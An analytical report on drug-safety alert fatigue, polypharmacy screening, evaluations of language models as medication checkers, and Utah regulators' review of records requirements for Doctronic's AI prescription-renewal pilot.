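Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off because clinicians ignore so many of them. The 2006 review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* covered 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. The 2006 review included other kinds of alert, so the figures don't show a trend, but there is little sign of improvement.

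Doctors can be right to override an alert. Pharmacy Times' *Customization of Drug Interaction Software* (2011) gives the example of an alert about aspirin with clopidogrel, two drugs that doctors very often prescribe together on purpose. Another alert, for clopidogrel with the statin atorvastatin, warned of an interaction that researchers had shown not to occur.

Useless alerts can lead people to dismiss useful ones too, which is known as *alert fatigue*. It is very uncertain how often this leads to bad decisions. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, clinicians should have heeded anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of the alerts they overrode. The reasons clinicians gave do little to reduce this uncertainty, because the most common were ones like "Will monitor", which a clinician might enter after careful judgement or just to close the window quickly.

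It isn't clear that interaction alerts protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed, but the fall in harmful interactions was not statistically significant. The estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds, with a range of uncertainty from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Classen and colleagues cite a more favourable finding from an earlier study, in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their Leapfrog score. But hospitals with better alerts may also be more careful in other ways.

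An invented example shows why a hospital might sensibly turn off some alerts that flag real dangers. Suppose 1,000 patients' medicine lists contain ten dangerous pairs of drugs. With all severity levels on, the checker issues 200 alerts, including all ten dangerous pairs. Tired clinicians act on 30% of the alerts, whether or not the pair is dangerous. With only severe alerts on, the checker issues 40 alerts, including eight of the dangerous pairs, and clinicians act on 80% of the alerts. On average, they would act on about six dangerous pairs with only severe alerts on, compared with three with all levels on.

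| Setting | Alerts | Dangerous pairs shown | Stopped by clinicians | Stopped if every alert leads to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 200 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Severe only | 40 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |

The stricter filter hides two dangerous drug pairs, but clinicians stop about twice as many dangerous pairs as they do with the looser filter. This result depends entirely on how much clinicians' attention falls as alerts increase, so a hospital would have to measure how its own staff respond before choosing a setting.

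### When an agent receives the alert

Software doesn't get tired, so an AI agent could act on the two-hundredth alert as reliably as on the first. In the example, that would make it better to turn on all alert levels instead of only severe alerts, because the agent would stop ten dangerous pairs rather than eight.

Whether a real agent behaves this way depends on how its developer connects it to the checker. If ordinary code blocks the renewal after any severe alert, the language model can't override the block. If the alert is only part of the text the model reads, the model may discount it, much as a doctor does. Doctronic says that a flag from any of its checks automatically connects the patient with a licensed physician. That sounds like the safer design, though the company doesn't explain which severity levels count as a flag.

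Acting on every alert also leads to needless referrals. With all levels on, the agent in the example refers 200 patients to a clinician, 190 of whom have no dangerous pair. With only severe alerts on, it refers 40, of whom 32 have none. Turning on all levels therefore catches two more dangerous pairs but adds 158 needless referrals, or 79 for each extra pair caught. That may be worth it for a pair that could cause a fatal bleed, but probably isn't for one that causes mild drowsiness.

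The people who receive those referrals can get alert fatigue too. If the clinician who receives the 200 cases acts on only 30% and approves the rest, the service stops three dangerous pairs, the same number as with no agent. A company should therefore track what happens to cases after escalation, because a high escalation rate alone doesn't show that the service is safe.

Renewals make the problem worse. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, a study of outpatient prescribing, clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03). If clinicians accepted half of the alerts for new drugs, for example, they would accept about 3% of those for drugs the patient had already taken. This is partly reasonable, because taking two drugs together for five years without trouble is some evidence that a patient tolerates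 them.

Every patient at a renewal service has taken the drug before. An agent that treats each alert as new will keep referring people whose doctors resolved the interaction long ago, but one that hides every familiar alert may miss a patient whose kidneys have since deteriorated. A reasonable compromise would be to silence an alert only if a clinician has already reviewed that pair of drugs and neither the doses nor the patient's health has changed since. The service can confirm the doses from pharmacy data, but it would often have to rely on patients to report changes in their health.

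### A painkiller that nobody listed

Martin, an invented patient, is 71 and takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat, along with metoprolol and atorvastatin. He also takes over-the-counter naproxen for his back most days. When a renewal service asks what medications he takes, he names only the three his doctor prescribed.

The checker codes all three medicines correctly and looks up three pairs. It finds no serious interaction, and the service renews Martin's apixaban. With naproxen on the list, it would have looked up six pairs, including apixaban with naproxen. Leaving one medicine out of a list of n removes 2/n of the pairs from the check, or half in Martin's case.

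Improving the later steps would not have helped Martin. Even a perfect database can't return an alert for a drug that isn't in the query, so the agent would have had no alert to heed. Surescripts wouldn't have shown the naproxen, because he bought it off the shelf.

This limits the agent's advantage. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the earlier example really had 14 dangerous pairs, four of which involved a medicine that nobody listed. An agent that acts on every alert would stop ten of the 14, or 71%. To stop more, the service would have to improve the list.

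The database can help with that if the service starts from apixaban rather than waiting for Martin to name a painkiller. The software can look up the nonprescription ingredients that interact seriously with apixaban and ask about each by its common names: "Do you ever take Aleve, Advil, Motrin or aspirin?" Martin then only has to recognise a product, as with the checklist in El Paso.

Utah's state office has proposed that the AI ask patients on clot-preventing drugs about *new* painkillers. Martin has taken naproxen for years, so he could truthfully answer no. Asking patients whether they ever take painkillers is safer than asking whether they have started any.

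The service can also warn people without knowing who is at risk. The renewal confirmation screen could tell every apixaban patient to speak to a pharmacist before taking naproxen or ibuprofen. This takes almost no effort and reaches patients who forgot to mention taking these drugs or preferred not to. But some patients will ignore the warning, just as some clinicians ignore their drug-interaction alerts.

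### Language models as interaction checkers

A language model might check for drug interactions from memory or with a drug database. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover both approaches, though several use small or old models.

The weakest results come from small models on unfamiliar drugs. *ColdDDI* (2026) tested 11 freely available models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on "cold-start" interactions, which involve drugs with no known interactions for a system to learn from. Without extra training for the task, the models' scores stayed close to 0.5, about what guessing would give. The share of true interactions found was close to either 0% or 100% in most results. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, found virtually all of them in one version of the test and none in another, probably because it gave the same answer for nearly every pair of drugs within each version.

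*RxSafeBench* (2025) is closer to a patient interview. Each of its 1,380 interaction cases contains a simulated consultation and three medicines, and the model must infer from the conversation which one is safe. GPT-4 had the highest score of the proprietary models on these cases, at 30.36%, which is slightly worse than guessing if exactly one option was right. The best proprietary score on the contraindication cases was 45.81%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the same kind of difficulty could arise with Martin. He might complain about his back without mentioning naproxen, and a good interviewer would then ask what he takes for it.

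Models do better when the task names the drugs. In *DART* (2025), a project built on Italian regulators' drug documents, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o matched or beat ordinary web-based interaction checkers unaided. Smaller open models became much more useful, without losing precision, when given summaries of the official documents.

That is a reason to divide the work between a language model, a database and fixed code. A service could use the model to build the medicine list, because it is good at interpreting phrases like "the little blue ones for my back" and asking follow-up questions. The database could then check the list, since it gives the same answer every time and an auditor can see which entry produced it. Fixed code could block the renewal. *DART* supports only part of this design, because it tested detection but not the interview that comes before it.

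The choice of answer key can also distort these tests. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) uses UpToDate's interaction checker as the reference for intensive-care patients. If the model finds a real interaction that UpToDate lacks, this method counts it as a false alarm. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using the official answers from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. However, competition questions include the written prescription, which a patient's account of their medicines lacks.

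The most useful test for a renewal service, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), had a language model review the medicines of 277 real patients in England for all kinds of prescribing problems, including interactions. A clinician judged that 206 patients had an issue that needed action. The system flagged all 206 and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71.

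It was much less reliable at identifying the specific issues, which it did correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients. Its whole output was right for 46.9% of the 277. This matters less for an eligibility gate, which only has to detect that something is wrong and pass the case to a clinician. An agent that also changed the treatment would need to get the details right.

The sample was also unusual, since three quarters of the patients had a problem. If a renewal service used the same system and only 10% of its applicants had a problem, then out of 1,000 requests the system would flag all 100 of those patients and about 152 others, so 60% of its referrals would be unnecessary. That is still a lower false-alarm rate than most hospital doctors seem to face, judging by how many alerts they override.

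## Screening patients who take many medicines

A language model that reviewed NHS patients' medicines did worse for patients who took more of them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* combined a clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Polypharmacy is common among the people most likely to need renewals. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* (Aro, Wojszel and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data in which the share of older adults taking five or more medicines ranged from 25% to 52% across European countries. Patient Safety Learning reports that more than one in seven people of all ages in England take at least five.

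A service's drug list limits which medicines it may renew, but the patient may take any number of others. If the developer tested the system one drug at a time, a patient who takes ten drugs can be in scope for each of them even though nobody has tested the system on a person who takes all ten.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Doctronic's 192 list entries make 18,336 pairs (n(n − 1)/2), which a database can hold. They also make about 1.2 million groups of three and about 15 quadrillion groups of ten. Most of those groups are unrealistic, such as those with five statins, but no trial could cover the rest.

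The number of pairs also affects how many eligible patients a gate turns away. Suppose the interaction checker has a 2% chance of flagging each harmless pair, independently of the others, and the service refers every patient with a flagged pair.

| Medicines | Pairs | Groups of three | Chance of at least one needless alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 60% |
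| 15 | 105 | 455 | 88% |

The 2% is hypothetical, and real alerts tend to cluster around certain drugs. But a company that tested this gate on patients taking three medicines would conclude that it admits 94% of eligible patients, when it would admit only 40% of those taking ten.

Looking up medicines in pairs can also miss harm that adds up across the list. Suppose four medicines each cause slight drowsiness. The database may rate all six pairs as minor, and a filter that shows only severe interactions will hide them, even if the four together make the patient likely to fall. Aro and colleagues give the example of excessive sedation from opioids, benzodiazepines and gabapentinoids (drugs for epilepsy and nerve pain).

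One remedy is to add up an effect across all the medicines a patient takes. The Anticholinergic Cognitive Burden Scale does this for drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine, because these drugs can worsen memory and make it hard to urinate. The Drug Burden Index helps to measure exposure to sedatives. But Aro and colleagues point out that such scales differ and have no universally accepted thresholds, so a company would have to choose and justify its own cut-off.

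Kidney disease can make several medicines unsafe at once, even if they don't interact, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood. If a patient with kidney disease takes six medicines, her doctor might need to lower several of the doses, but each renewal could look routine when reviewed separately.

Renewing drugs one at a time can also preserve an old mistake. In a *prescribing cascade*, a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it. Years later the patient may be stable on both. An interview about either drug would show a valid prescription, a reason for taking it and no new symptoms.

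### Beers and STOPP/START

Doctors have published lists of rules, called explicit criteria, for spotting prescriptions that may be unsuitable for older people. Mark Beers, a US physician, developed the first such list in 1991 for nursing homes. The American Geriatrics Society now maintains the Beers Criteria and has aimed to update them every three years since 2012. The latest full update is *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023), according to Firebaugh's January 2026 training presentation, *Medications-Beers Criteria*. The society has since published a companion list of safer treatments, announced in *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025).

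The main European set of rules is STOPP/START. STOPP rules identify drugs that a patient may be better off without, and START rules identify useful treatments that are missing. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, which has 190 rules (133 STOPP and 57 START), up from 114 in the second. Eleven physicians from eight countries voted on each rule.

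The table lists the five Beers categories from HIGN's *American Geriatrics Society (AGS) 2023 Updated AGS Beers Criteria®*, along with some STOPP/START rules. The last column is a judgement about a service like Doctronic's, which has an interview and a pharmacy history.

| Rule | Information needed | Could the service get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beers: drugs older people should generally avoid | Age, medicine list | Mostly |
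| Beers: drugs to avoid with certain diseases | Diagnoses | Only those the patient knows and reports |
| Beers: drugs to use with caution | Age, medicine list, other risks | Partly |
| Beers: harmful combinations | Complete medicine list | Partly, since shop-bought medicines depend on the patient |
| Beers: drugs to avoid or reduce with weak kidneys | Recent kidney test | Rarely, without the laboratory result |
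| STOPP: a drug with no good reason for it | The reason for every drug | Partly |
| STOPP: two drugs of the same class | Medicine list | Mostly |
| STOPP: benzodiazepines for four weeks or more | Dates of supply | Mostly |
| START: missing treatment for fragile bones | Fractures, bone scans | Rarely |

Under Doctronic's protocol, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug being renewed. To apply the STOPP rule about reasons, it would have to ask the same question about every other drug on the list. This would lengthen the interview, but patients can often answer the question.

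Even with a kidney result, STOPP might not rule out Joan's renewal. The panel considered and rejected a rule against ACE inhibitors, the class that includes lisinopril, for patients with an eGFR below 30. The eGFR estimates kidney function from a blood test, and a value below 30 means severe disease. A poor kidney result is therefore a reason for a clinician to review Joan's case, and an automatic refusal would be stricter than the panel's criteria.

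### SENATOR and OPERAM

Two large European trials tested whether software that applies STOPP/START protects patients. SENATOR enrolled 1,537 older people with several illnesses at six hospitals. According to the trial protocol, *The effect of SENATOR*, staff entered each patient's medical history, prescriptions, selected laboratory results, electrocardiogram, and cognitive and functional status. A renewal interview would gather far less. For half of the patients, the software produced recommendations that the hospital doctors were free to ignore.

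Doctors followed about 15% of the advice. Within 14 days, 24.5% of the patients with a report had an adverse drug reaction, compared with 24.8% of those without one.

*Computer-generated STOPP/START recommendations* (2020) found that 61% of the recommendations were potentially harmful, irrelevant or possibly of low relevance to the patient. Doctors were more likely to follow the more relevant ones, so the low uptake partly reflects good judgement. Some doctors may also have felt that long-term prescriptions were the family doctor's responsibility.

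In *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*, Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021) tested a review in which a research doctor and a pharmacist used the software, then discussed its suggestions with the patient and the hospital doctor. The review took 97 minutes per patient on average. They enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over who had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five long-term drugs. They randomised the hospital doctors, so that all of a doctor's patients in the trial received either the review or usual care.

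Of the patients who had the review, 86% received at least one recommendation, and for 62% of those patients at least one was in effect two months later. This uptake was much better than in SENATOR, but the estimated effect on hospital admissions was still small. Over the following year, 21.9% of the review group and 22.4% of the usual-care group had a drug-related admission. The estimated reduction in the rate was 5%, with an uncertainty range from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase.

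Blum and colleagues suggest several reasons. The effect of one review may not last a year, because other doctors keep changing the prescriptions. Family doctors received only a written report. Nearly a fifth of the patients died within the year, which left less time for any benefit to appear. Some common recommendations, such as laxatives for people on opioids, were unlikely to prevent many admissions.

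Their data suggest another explanation. Two months after the review, 41.8% of the review group were still taking a drug that met the STOPP criteria for overuse, compared with 42.1% of the usual-care group. Individual recommendations had taken effect, but the proportion of patients with a problem had hardly changed.

O'Mahony and colleagues contrast these trials with an earlier one at a single hospital, where a physician explained each recommendation to the treating doctors in person. The doctors acted on 81% of the STOPP and 87% of the START recommendations, and adverse drug reactions fell significantly. Much of that success may be due to the physician, who could leave out bad advice and argue for good advice.

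An automated gate wouldn't have SENATOR's uptake problem, since a company can program it to act on every flag. But a gate that referred everyone with at least one recommendation would have referred 86% of the OPERAM patients, even after a doctor and a pharmacist had screened the recommendations. O'Mahony and colleagues cite an analysis in which over half of the software's original suggestions were not relevant to the patient.

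### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent British trial also found no improvement. *Optimising polypharmacy management in primary care* (2025) followed 1,727 patients at 37 general practices who each took at least five regular medicines and had at least one sign of inappropriate prescribing. In half of the practices, GPs and pharmacists reviewed patients' medicines together, with supporting software, training, feedback and extra payments. After 26 weeks, both groups averaged 2.3 such signs per patient. Payne, Annaw and colleagues add in *Improving medicines use in people with polypharmacy in primary care* that treatment had become slightly less of a burden and that less complex patients may have benefited.

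This matches the wider evidence. epocrates' *Prescribing interventions may cut meds for seniors, but broader impact still unclear* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 118 trials with over 417,000 older adults. The prescribing interventions removed about half a medicine per patient but made no substantial difference to falls, hospital admissions or deaths.

Bischof, Schmidt-Ilsinger and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a community pharmacy-based structured medication review on drug-related problems*, report the most encouraging result for an interview-based service. In 14 Vienna pharmacies, they tested a review for adults taking at least eight drugs, using only a medication history and a face-to-face interview. The review reduced drug-related problems by about 70%. This figure is for problems, not injuries, but it shows that a pharmacist can learn a good deal from a structured conversation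 with the patient.

Software prompts can also lead doctors to stop unsuitable drugs, though stopping them isn't always safe. Sung and colleagues (2026) reported a trial with 201 primary-care physicians in Massachusetts in which one type of prompt made stopping such drugs 40% more likely and another made it 26% more likely. With the second type, 3.9% of patients died, compared with 1.4% with the first and 1.8% under usual care. The difference may be due to chance, and the trial's reporting system recorded no serious adverse events. In five Canadian care homes, software reports also increased the number of residents who came off an unsuitable drug (Consultant360), but the residents with reports had more falls (Drug Topics, 2025).

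Studies of AI have mostly measured how well it finds medication problems. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Polypharmacy Among Older Adults* describes a Turkish web application that worked about 100 times faster than a manual search of the literature. In one nursing home, another tool detected potentially inappropriate drugs in 86.9% of patients. Those results may well be accurate, but flagging almost everyone does little to help decide who is eligible. Aro and colleagues conclude that AI tools still need prospective evidence that they benefit patients.

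The NHS study shows what goes wrong in complicated cases. Of the model's 178 failures, 153 involved a poor grasp of the patient's situation or of how care works, and the other 25 were factual errors. The model mistook two strengths of ramipril for an accidental duplicate, although the patient needed both tablets for a 3.75 mg dose. It also recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all four heart medicines she had come off nine months earlier.

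Its results also varied between runs. When the researchers ran the same records again, it flagged 96% of the patients it had flagged before, but left unflagged only 63% of those it hadn't. If a gate varied this way, an eligible patient who gave the same answers on both days might get a renewal on Monday and a referral on Tuesday.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, which had no access to reference works, so current models may well do better. But it was given only coded entries, without doctors' notes, and even a better model couldn't account for a treatment goal missing from the record.

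### A limit on the number of medicines

A company could avoid many of these difficulties by accepting only patients who take fewer than, say, five medicines. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, and an auditor can check it. The rule also excludes many of the patients for whom the NHS model did worst.

It would also exclude many older people. According to the American Geriatrics Society, more than 66% of them use three or more prescription drugs. Aro and colleagues report that in Poland, 42% of people aged 65 and over and 55% of those aged 80 and over collected at least five prescription medicines within six months.

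Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants take five or more medicines. Of those 300, 45 are ineligible for other reasons, as are 28 of the remaining 700. With no other checks, excluding everyone who takes five or more medicines would cut the share of admitted users who are ineligible from 7.3% to 4%. It would also turn away 255 eligible people, nearly six for each ineligible person it stopped.

The limit would miss both invented patients. Joan takes one prescription drug, and Martin takes four medicines including the naproxen, two of which are dangerous together. Aro and colleagues stress that a short list can contain unsuitable drugs and a long one can be entirely appropriate. The number of medicines is also a poor guide to where an AI will fail. In the NHS study, the number of medicines, age and number of conditions together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's scores.

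Counting medicines is also hard, because the company would have to decide whether to include creams, vitamins and last month's antibiotic, and whether two strengths of ramipril are one medicine or two. If users know the limit, some will leave out a medicine to stay under it, and the interaction check won't include that medicine.

Patients who take many medicines have the most to gain from easier renewals, because someone with ten prescriptions has ten drugs that could run out. Those excluded by the limit would go back to their usual clinic, where a doctor may review the whole list or approve the request with little thought.

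A limit makes more sense if it is temporary and reflects what the company has tested. The company could report results separately for patients on one to four medicines, five to nine, and ten or more, and open the service to each group once the results are good enough. Until then, it could refer patients with long medicine lists to a pharmacist for review instead of refusing them. The Vienna trial gives some reason to expect that such reviews would find real problems.

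### Doctronic's claim about multiple medicines

Doctronic has no such limit and presents handling polypharmacy as one of its strengths. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many older Americans need several medicines and that the system is "really good at handling that" because it checks all drug–drug interactions at every renewal.

Repeating the check at each renewal can catch an interaction that a rushed clinic might overlook, such as when a specialist has added a drug since the last renewal, as long as the new prescription is in the data. But interactions are only one of the five Beers categories. The company's database also screens for contraindications, which covers some of the rules about diseases if the patient reports the disease. Neither check can supply a missing kidney test result, and a check for interacting pairs doesn't add up the mild sedation caused by many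 drugs or assess whether the patient still needs each one.

Pavelle also said that many users come back almost immediately for a second prescription, and sometimes a third. Each request may pass on its own without anyone reviewing the patient's whole treatment. The first-phase results in Fierce Healthcare's report combine all patients, however many medicines they take, so they can't show whether the AI does as well with patients who take ten medicines as with those who take one.

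## Checking answers against records

A service can compare a patient's answers with records that someone else keeps. In the US, the two main kinds are the *dispensing history*, which lists the medicines that pharmacies have supplied, and the *electronic health record* (EHR), which a clinic or hospital keeps on its own patients. The two can help catch different wrong answers.

### What a dispensing history can contradict

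Doctronic gets patients' dispensing histories from Surescripts. If Joan reports taking 20 mg of lisinopril but a pharmacy supplied 40 mg tablets last month, the service can detect the mismatch and refer her. A history can also show a drug she forgot to mention, or a six-month gap in supplies to a patient who claims never to miss a dose.

But a fill shows only that somebody collected the tablets, not whether the patient took them, what they were for, or why the supplies stopped. A patient who never refilled a drug may have had an allergic reaction or found it too expensive.

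A drug stopped in hospital is especially easy to miss. Say a patient collects 90 days of a blood pressure drug on 1 March, and a hospital doctor stops it on 20 March. The history will look normal until the end of May, and the patient will still have a bottle to photograph. Doctronic's query looks for a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, but stopping a drug may not produce a prescription.

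### What a health record adds

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memo of 6 May 2026, an EHR may hold more than diagnoses and laboratory results, such as blood pressure and heart rate readings that show a dose has become too strong, or a reaction the patient had after a single tablet. It may also record a clinician's suspicion that the patient isn't taking the drug or is passing it on to someone else.

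The table compares the two sources on some facts that could make a renewal unsafe.

| Fact | Dispensing history | Health record | How the record can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kidney disease | At most a hint, such as a reduced dose | Blood results, diagnosis | Nobody ordered the test or entered the diagnosis |
| Pregnancy | At most a hint, such as prescribed prenatal vitamins | Test result, antenatal notes | It is too early, or another clinic provides the care |
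| Bipolar disorder | A strong hint if a pharmacy has supplied lithium | Diagnosis, psychiatrist's notes | A separate psychiatric clinic holds the notes |
| Drug stopped in hospital | Nothing until the supply should have run out | Discharge summary | The summary never reached the record the service retrieved |
| Reaction to a single dose | A drug that the patient never refilled | Allergy entry | The patient never reported it |
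| Naproxen bought in a shop | Nothing | A note, if a clinician asked | Nobody asked |

As the last two rows show, much of a health record began as something a patient told a clinician, so Martin's doctor may have no more information about his naproxen than the renewal service has.

### How complete the records are

Most US clinicians keep electronic records, but their systems often don't connect. The office reports that about 96% of non-federal general hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified EHR systems in 2021. It also says pharmacists still frequently find discrepancies in medicine lists when patients move between hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. Joan's kidney result could be in the files of the hospital that operated on her knee but missing from her own doctor's.

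A federal framework called TEFCA is meant to let record networks exchange files nationally. Olsen (2026) reports in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* that the number of records exchanged through it has grown rapidly, and that the federal regulator has awarded a contract to oversee its data-sharing rules. Some companies hold data back. Fewer may now be doing this, but some could be doing it often (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*).

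A gate's designer needs to know what proportion of people with a disqualifying condition have it written down in the record that a query returns. For kidney disease, the available evidence is discouraging. In *Factors associated with awareness of chronic kidney disease*, only 12% of people with the disease had a related code.

### When the record is silent

Software can easily turn "no diagnosis found" into "no disease". To see how much that matters, let *p* be the share of applicants with a condition and *r* the share of those people whose record shows it. If nobody's record lists the condition wrongly, then among applicants with no entry

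**share who have the condition = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]**

This is the leak share formula for a gate that stops a fraction *r* of ineligible people and admits everyone else. The results here use the CDC's estimates of kidney disease among people with high blood pressure.

| Share of cases that the record shows (*r*) | All adults with high blood pressure | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
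| 0% (no record found) | 21% | 39% |
| 12% | 19% | 36% |
| 50% | 12% | 24% |
| 90% | 3% | 6% |

If Joan's record is as sparse as those in the awareness study, finding no kidney disease listed in it lowers the chance that she has the disease only from 39% to 36%. Records of patients being treated for high blood pressure may well be more complete, because their doctors have a reason to test them. But even if those records listed half of all cases, Joan would still have about a one in four chance of having kidney disease when her record doesn't list it.

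A recent normal blood result is much better evidence than an empty list, because someone had to test the patient's kidney function to produce it. A gate should therefore request the result and its date, and record the answer as normal, abnormal or unknown. "Unknown" covers a patient with no retrievable record, a record with no test in it, and a test from four years ago.

How the service should handle an unknown depends on the drug. An unknown hardly matters for a hay fever tablet. For lisinopril, the service could order a blood test and supply 30 days of tablets so that Joan doesn't go without treatment while she waits. For a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, it may be right to withhold the renewal until a clinician has seen a result.

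Records can also list conditions the patient doesn't have, such as a pregnancy that ended last year or a diagnosis that a specialist later ruled out. If the record contradicts the patient, the service should therefore hand the case to someone who can find out which is right, as Doctronic's protocol already requires for conflicting information.

### Utah compares the AI with ordinary care

The Utah office wrote its memo to decide whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' electronic health records (EHRs), after critics objected that the AI was renewing prescriptions without them. The office accepts that an EHR gives a sounder basis for decisions that depend on recent laboratory or examination results, but it replies mainly that clinicians often work without one in ordinary care.

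The office first compares the AI to pharmacists. In most states, pharmacists who can't reach the prescriber can refill a non-controlled long-term medicine from the dispensing history alone. Only Arizona and Oklahoma limit this to declared emergencies. Emergency departments often treat patients they don't know, and may have only Surescripts or the patient's word to rely on. Telehealth companies have for years renewed prescriptions for people whose earlier records they usually can't see. In the office's view, requiring an EHR would hold the AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

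The office then explains why this comparison "is not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". An emergency doctor can examine the patient and measure vital signs, and often prescribes only a short course. A pharmacist talks to the customer face to face and may remember them. Doctronic's AI has neither advantage. The pilot is also for chronic care, where the office concedes that missing history matters most.

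A pharmacist's emergency refill is also a stopgap until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic offers an alternative to asking the prescriber. In a June letter to the state's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that a refill request can be an important opportunity to spot a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. Missing that opportunity once, over a holiday weekend, matters less than missing it at every renewal.

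### Requiring records or recommending them

The office considered three options.

| Option | What Doctronic must do on the first or second visit | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A: hard requirement | Retrieve the patient's EHR from another provider, or arrange a free telehealth appointment | No AI renewal |
| B: soft encouragement | Recommend retrieving the EHR, or else a free telehealth appointment | The renewal can go ahead, and Doctronic records the reason for declining |
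| C: no change | Nothing new | Not applicable |

The office recommended B. It argued that A would add little safety, because the drug list already leaves out the riskiest medicines and a physician still reviews every renewal in the first phase. It considered B roughly comparable to existing services and wanted the data B would produce, including why patients decline.

Option B should work reasonably well for people who make honest mistakes. If Joan doesn't know about her kidney disease, she has no reason to refuse, and retrieving her record might turn up the blood result. It works badly for people who conceal something, because a patient who knows the record would count against them can decline, cite privacy, and carry on. Krishnaswamy and colleagues found the same weakness in loan applications. The British pharmacy regulator chose the stricter course for long-term conditions that need monitoring,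 and expects prescribers to verify the history.

Option A also has a weakness, because the record its free appointment would start at Doctronic would begin with whatever the patient told the clinician. It would add independent evidence only if the clinician ordered a test or obtained the old notes. The record would still be useful, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had released the company's AI from the telehealth duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

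### How many people a hard requirement would exclude

The office's argument against A is largely about access. It cites two national estimates of the share of US adults without a primary care provider, 9.7% from a federal survey and about 25% from the health research organisation KFF. For Utah, it gives 22.1%, and these adults may have no regular doctor whose record the service could retrieve. The office worries that many of them live in rural areas or are between doctors, and so have the most to gain from the pilot.

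Losing access would harm eligible patients. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Some of those people presumably stopped because they couldn't get a renewal, and a gate that turns away eligible patients could add to their number.

Still, 22.1% is a poor estimate of how many people option A would exclude. Someone without a doctor could take the free appointment, so A would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and also turned down the appointment. Every applicant also has an existing prescription, so at least one clinician has treated them, perhaps at an urgent care centre. But even if an applicant has a regular doctor, that doctor's system may not share its records. The office could have estimated how many people A would exclude by trying to retrieve records for a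 few hundred applicants and offering the appointment to those whose records it couldn't retrieve.

### Does the drug list already remove the risk?

The office's safety argument for B depends on the drug list, but the list still includes many drugs for which a health record matters. For example, lisinopril and related drugs can harm a fetus, so the service would need to know whether a patient is pregnant.

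Of the 192 entries on the signed list, 19 contain an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril, a closely related drug such as losartan, or a diuretic. Doctors normally check kidney function and potassium in patients who take these drugs. Another eight are contraceptives that contain oestrogen. Of the conditions relevant to their use, women in El Paso most often missed high blood pressure, which a single reading in a health record could reveal.

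Together these make up 27 entries, or 14% of the list. Their share of *renewals* could be quite different, because patients will request some drugs far more often than others. Doctronic described its pilot as covering the most commonly prescribed medicines in Utah, so common drugs such as lisinopril may well make up a larger share of renewals than of list entries. The list in use may also differ slightly from the signed one. The office reports that clinical experts had several riskier drugs removed before launch, though Fierce Healthcare still counted 191 drugs seven months into the pilot.

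The list leaves out controlled substances and injectables such as insulin, which limits the harm a wrong renewal can do. It does much less to reduce the number of wrong renewals, since Joan is as likely to have undiagnosed kidney disease whether or not the service also renews opioids.

### Extra rules for the riskier drugs

The office itself seems to have had doubts about some drugs on the list, because it ends the memo with special rules for them.

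| Drugs | Proposed checks | Physician visits |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | First fill of 30 days; current laboratory values on file before any release; questions about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures | About day 90, then twice a year |
| Long-term prednisone | Documented review of blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands, which can stop making enough natural steroid | Day 60, then every three months |
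| Short, tapering courses of steroids | No AI renewal | Each course needs its own active prescription |
| Chlorthalidone | A set of blood tests on file within 30 days of the first refill | Day 90, with salts in the blood and blood pressure |
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | Removal from the list | – |

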